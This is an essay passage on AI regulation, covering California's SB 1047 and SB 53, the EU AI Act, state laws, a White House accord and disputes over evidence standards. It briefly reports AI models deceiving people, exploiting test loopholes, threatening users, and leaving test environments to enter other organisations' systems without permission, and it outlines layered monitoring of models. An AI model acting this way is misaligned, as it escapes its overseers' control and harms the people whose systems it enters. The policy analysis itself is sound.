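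Some decisions about AI may also be as hard to reverse as CFC releases were. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than if the weights were private. If a later test revealed a dangerous ability, it would be too late for officials to contain that model, though they could still act on the next one.

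*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) is the best-known attempt to test the comparison. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. Sceptics had argued that preparation for AI risk was unlikely to succeed because the danger was new and complicated, lay many years ahead, and worried few leading scientists. They also expected much of the work to be useless if the danger did not appear, and to give the people doing it little feedback. Grace asked how far recombinant DNA research in 1975 shared these disadvantages.

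The recombinant DNA case resembled the AI case in several ways. The biologists were also reasoning outside their own fields about events that nobody had seen. Most of their precautions were useful only if the danger was real, although better laboratory safety was worth having anyway. But DNA risks were less novel, because doctors could respond to a new disease with familiar measures such as gloves and quarantine. People who worried about AI were discussing government by machines, for which no familiar measures existed. The DNA warning also had stronger support from leading scientists in the field than the AI warning did.

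The gap in scientific support has narrowed since 2015. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for the methods behind modern AI. LeCun has called such fears exaggerated. Scientists were also divided at Asilomar, where James Watson changed his mind about the need for precautions, but most of his colleagues still voted for precautions they had agreed in some detail. The 2023 statement was one sentence long and proposed no precautions.

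In one respect, the case for early action may also be stronger for AI misuse than it was for recombinant DNA. Pausing the DNA experiments had little value if the organisms were harmless, but companies that fix old software and protect their passwords benefit even if AI never causes a catastrophe, because ordinary criminals exploit the same weaknesses.

### Why they may not

CFC propellants were one product with a few main uses, and most of their users lost little by switching to alternatives such as hand pumps. General-purpose AI writes software, helps scientists and answers questions for a large part of the world, and it has no such simple substitute. In this respect it resembles fossil fuels more than CFC propellants, and governments have been slow to limit fossil fuels despite having much better evidence of harm than they have for AI.

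The comparison is weaker still because there is no agreed model of harm. Chemists who disagreed about ozone could argue over the speed of a particular reaction, while people who disagree about losing control of AI often disagree about what the steps would be. "Catastrophic AI risk" also covers dangers with different causes, so someone who wants a rule against one of them needs evidence about that danger. Zero Energy is evidence about cyberattacks, and adding it to a survey about extinction does not strengthen the case for either danger.

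These objections are strong against a general limit on AI and weaker against narrow measures. American agencies did not ban all CFCs in 1978, and the NIH did not stop genetic research. AI companies have added filters for biology without withdrawing their chatbots. The main drawback of such a filter is that it blocks some legitimate research, which may matter considerably to a virologist but very little to most users. But filters do not restrict someone who runs an open model at home, and the attackers the NCSC described were already using cheap open models.

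Vermeer suggested in 2024 that the right precedent would depend on how AI developed. If dangerous AI needed large resources and equipment that governments could monitor, rules like those for nuclear technology might suit it. If it was easy to obtain, genetic engineering would be a closer precedent. So far AI fits both descriptions. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so officials can identify the companies that do it, but once such a model exists, breaking into a defended network can cost $168.

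## What have officials accepted so far as grounds for AI rules?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at the few companies that could afford to build the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. No AI system had caused mass casualties in the meantime, but companies had published more worrying test results, and the new bill required much less of them.

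### The bill that failed

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computer operations. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, explains that the bill would have required developers to assess risks and be able to shut a model down completely, with a new state Board of Frontier Models overseeing them. Developers would also have had to give safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The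 Consumer Product Safety Commission applied a similar test of "unreasonable risk" to spray cans in the 1970s.

Some opponents wanted evidence of past incidents. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had misused such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but this standard would let a state act only after mass deaths had occurred.

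Democrats on the US House science committee published a letter in which Zoe Lofgren, their senior member, raised two objections with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and ample evidence of other harms such as discrimination. She also noted that developers could be liable if a model caused critical harm, though they had no standardized test to confirm that it could not. Roll Call (2024) reported that eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, made a similar point to Newsom on 15 August, describing the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks as "still in their infancy".

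The objection about testing is the stronger of the two. A company cannot easily obey a limit that nobody knows how to measure, and such a limit is harder to apply fairly. But the Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors for years on "reasonable assurance" without an agreed way to calculate the odds of an accident.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His call for "empirical evidence and science" was therefore not a demand for observed harm, although it sounds like one. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which is closer to a projection than to a record of injuries. He did not specify what result would have been enough.

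He mainly objected that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost. A small specialized model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict rules even when people used it for basic tasks. The first half of this criticism has held up well. The law review article cites a projection that the cost of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, a model of that size would have cost less than $100 million within about a year and a half, and the bill would not have covered it. State officials could have adjusted the operations threshold from 2027, but could not have lowered the cost threshold.

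An earlier draft also covered any model expected to perform as well as the largest ones. Legislators removed that clause under political pressure, so the bill's opponents were partly responsible for the gap that Newsom criticized.

Senator Scott Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis. In a statement from his office, he argued that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. Google and other large companies had opposed the bill, as had Mozilla, which makes open-source software. The veto message does not show how much their opposition influenced the veto.

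### What had changed by the time of SB 53?

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked three senior academics to lead a study of how the state should regulate AI. Their report, published by Bommasani and colleagues in June 2025, found that evidence of both weapons risks and loss-of-control risks had grown since the veto.

Much of that evidence came from AI companies. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. Researchers had also found more cases of models deceiving people or exploiting loopholes in tests, though the report described the effects as "currently benign".

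Officials accepted demonstrations and expert judgements as grounds, with no record of a catastrophe or near-catastrophe. The companies had mixed motives, because a warning about a powerful model can also advertise it. But safeguards cost money and annoy some customers, so Anthropic's decision to add them is better evidence of real concern than a warning alone.

The report recommended that the state require companies to publish more about their models, protect whistleblowers, encourage outside evaluation and collect reports of harm, but it did not endorse any bill. It argued for these measures partly because the evidence was incomplete and the measures would produce more evidence.

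SB 53 follows much of this advice. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who disclose serious dangers. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

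SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Legislators were writing a rule about a harm that nobody had observed. But the law does not forbid a company to release a dangerous model, and it leaves out the shutdown requirement and oversight board that were in SB 1047. A company can be penalized for breaking its own published framework, but it decides most of what goes into that framework.

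SB 53 also kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for selecting models by size. The threshold is easier to defend in a disclosure law like SB 53, where covering a harmless model imposes some unnecessary paperwork, than in a law like SB 1047, where it could delay a useful product. A threshold that misses a dangerous model is a problem under either law.

The official explanations for SB 53 mention no particular test or incident. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, cited the expert report, the need to balance safety with innovation, and the lack of a national policy. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) described the report as an "empirical, science-based analysis" of what advanced models could do and the risks they posed.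 New evidence probably influenced the decision through that report. However, the bill became weaker as the evidence became stronger, so the two decisions don't show whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 in 2024. The milder terms probably mattered more, since his message devotes much more space to balance than to dangerous models.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

In 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other academics argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. Bommasani later became a lead writer of California's report, which accepted a wide range of evidence. The two positions are compatible if governments need strong evidence for rules that are costly or hard to reverse, and less for rules that mainly require companies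 to provide information.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the cost of a rule matters. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A disclosure law costs companies $50 million a year and prevents 1% of such catastrophes, because somebody occasionally spots a danger in a company's report. The law is worth its cost if the chance of a catastrophe is above 0.5% a year:

$50 million ÷ (0.01 × $1 trillion) = 0.005

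A limit on powerful models costs $50 billion a year but prevents half of all catastrophes. It is worth its cost only if the chance is above 10% a year:

$50 billion ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.1

Someone who put the chance at 2% could consistently support the first rule and oppose the second. But if the catastrophe were a hundred times worse, both thresholds would fall a hundredfold, and the same person should support both rules. This is why people who fear human extinction will accept strict rules on weaker evidence than those who fear a very bad cyberattack.

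The main weakness in the argument of Bommasani and the other academics is that waiting can also commit officials to an outcome they can't reverse, since no later rule can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. A high standard of proof is easier to defend when officials can still act after the evidence arrives.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the chance of catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. They think governments should avoid acting on such speculation.

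Existing estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are poorly grounded, and waiting would not improve them quickly. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% if the true risk were 1% a year and 99% if it were 0.1%, so ten quiet years would do little to show which figure was right.

But the same lack of data undermines claims that the risk is negligible, because nobody can calibrate a forecast of 0.01% any better than one of 5%. Officials have also acted without a probability estimate before, as the NIH did when it restricted recombinant DNA research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is good against rules that depend on a particular probability, but much weaker against rules that would be worth having across a wide range of probabilities.

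Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof can prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to meet it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft changed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid writing down dangers, because an injured customer's lawyer can use an engineer's email as evidence that the company knew. Companies may therefore never create these documents if the government waits for proof before requiring them.

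Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what companies may do with AI, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how companies work, for example by making them register models, assess risks, hire outside evaluators or report incidents. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

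This argument is persuasive up to a point, and it removes much of the disagreement with Bommasani and the other academics. But Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the cost of unnecessary registration "practically negligible". A form may cost little, but a full outside risk assessment requires skilled staff and access to secret systems, which are harder for a small company to provide. The two kinds of rule can also overlap. If auditors must approve a safety plan before a company can release its model, a process rule can keep the product off the market.

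Process rules can also fail in the opposite way, when companies produce documents that do not make anyone safer. The steamboat inspections of 1838 similarly did not stop boilers from exploding. A company that must report alarming test results may also run fewer tests, unless the law requires them. Casper and colleagues anticipate part of this problem and propose outside assessments. They also propose letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

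They also accuse industries of demanding more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did. Five of the seventeen academics had company ties that the 2024 article did not disclose, which is a fair criticism of the article but does not refute the argument. The historical examples, like the European Environment Agency's, are mostly dangers that proved real. A demand for better evidence looks more reasonable in a case like the swine flu programme of 1976.

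### Which rules demand information, and which restrict a product?

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues checked which of fifteen kinds of process rule governments had adopted. The European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States had fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI safety. American states have since filled some of the gaps.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes the broadest duties. Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Companies that make models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply.

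The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, a power the American state laws do not give officials. If the Commission's own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", it can order a company to reduce the risk. The law defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable" harm, much as the American ozone clause of 1977 referred to effects that officials could reasonably anticipate.

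The Act's preamble justifies these duties by listing dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, that it says international work has identified. It cites no particular test or accident. Politics and timing also mattered. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and negotiators settled most of those now in the Act in 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous.

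New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final version that was closer to California's law and left out that ban. When she signed the bill in December 2025, Hochul said that it built on California's framework and that the federal government had failed to act.

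Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). California's expert report had recommended more outside evaluation, but the state's law, SB 53, does not require audits. It is not clear what evidence persuaded Illinois's legislators to require them.

### The White House accord

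The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

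The accord has no legal force, though it mentions that governments might later turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Recent incidents may have influenced the accord, which asks companies to ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this request to disclosures earlier in the year. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also reported models reaching beyond their test environments. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they are stronger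 evidence than a model's threats in a fictional office scenario because they happened on real networks.

Basu also presents the accord as a response to a run of safety failures. But this is the journalists' interpretation, since the officials they quote did not give the incidents as the reason, and Trump mostly praised the industry's ability to police itself. The wording about hacking is so specific that the incidents probably shaped it. They do not explain why the administration chose a voluntary agreement. Trump's resistance to new AI rules is a more likely reason.

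On 3 December the White House published deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

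The same statement contains a rare official judgement about evidence. The government concluded that discoveries affecting cryptography, announced by AI companies, did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement does not explain how officials reached this conclusion or what they would have done if they had found such a threat.

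CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a separate federal framework asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them. Advocacy groups asked Trump to make the framework public in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, dated 9 September 2026. While the framework remained confidential, outsiders could not check what test result would lead officials to object to a model.

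### Anthropic's bill and the meaning of "imminent"

In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model, but only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It did not require evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

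There are good reasons to involve a court. Blocking a model could cost a company billions of dollars, and an administration might use that power to punish a company it disliked. A judge would make officials present their evidence and would let the company answer it.

The word "imminent" is the greater difficulty because it concerns how soon the harm would come as well as how likely it is. CFCs would have failed this test in 1976, since scientists expected the damage to build up over decades. Suppose tests showed that an unreleased AI model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The government might have strong evidence of this ability but none that anyone was about to use it. If a court required a known plot, officials could not act until after the release, which would be too late if the company had published the weights. If the court accepted the test result alone, the standard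 would be much less demanding than it sounds. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by specifying which findings would count.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main information required | Power to restrict a model | Main official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force | Documents, risk assessments, incident reports | Yes | Dangers identified in international work |
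| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety frameworks, incident reports | No | Expert report; no national policy |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports | No | California's example; no national policy |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 2027; audits in 2028 | As in California, plus yearly audits | No | Unclear |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal checks and outside audits | No | Industry can police itself |
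| Anthropic's bill | Draft | Not final | Yes, through a court | Not an official measure |

### What moved officials?

No official justified any of these measures with a numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe, whereas agencies in the ozone debate could cite a projected loss of 7%. Demonstrations had some influence in California, where the governor relied on a report that described them. Incidents probably influenced part of the White House accord.

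Politics and cost explain more of the differences between the measures than the evidence does. Officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington could read the same published test results, but only the EU gave itself the power to withdraw a model. The California and New York legislatures both passed bans on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the bans did not become law, while disclosure rules did. The three state laws are limited evidence of agreement. New York built on California's law and Illinois adopted a similar one, so they may reflect one judgement about the evidence more than three separate ones.

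The disclosure laws will give officials more evidence, but none of the measures in force requires officials to restrict a model after a specified finding. If a company reported next year that its model could help a novice start a pandemic, California could check whether the company had followed its own safety framework, but SB 53 would not let the state stop the release.
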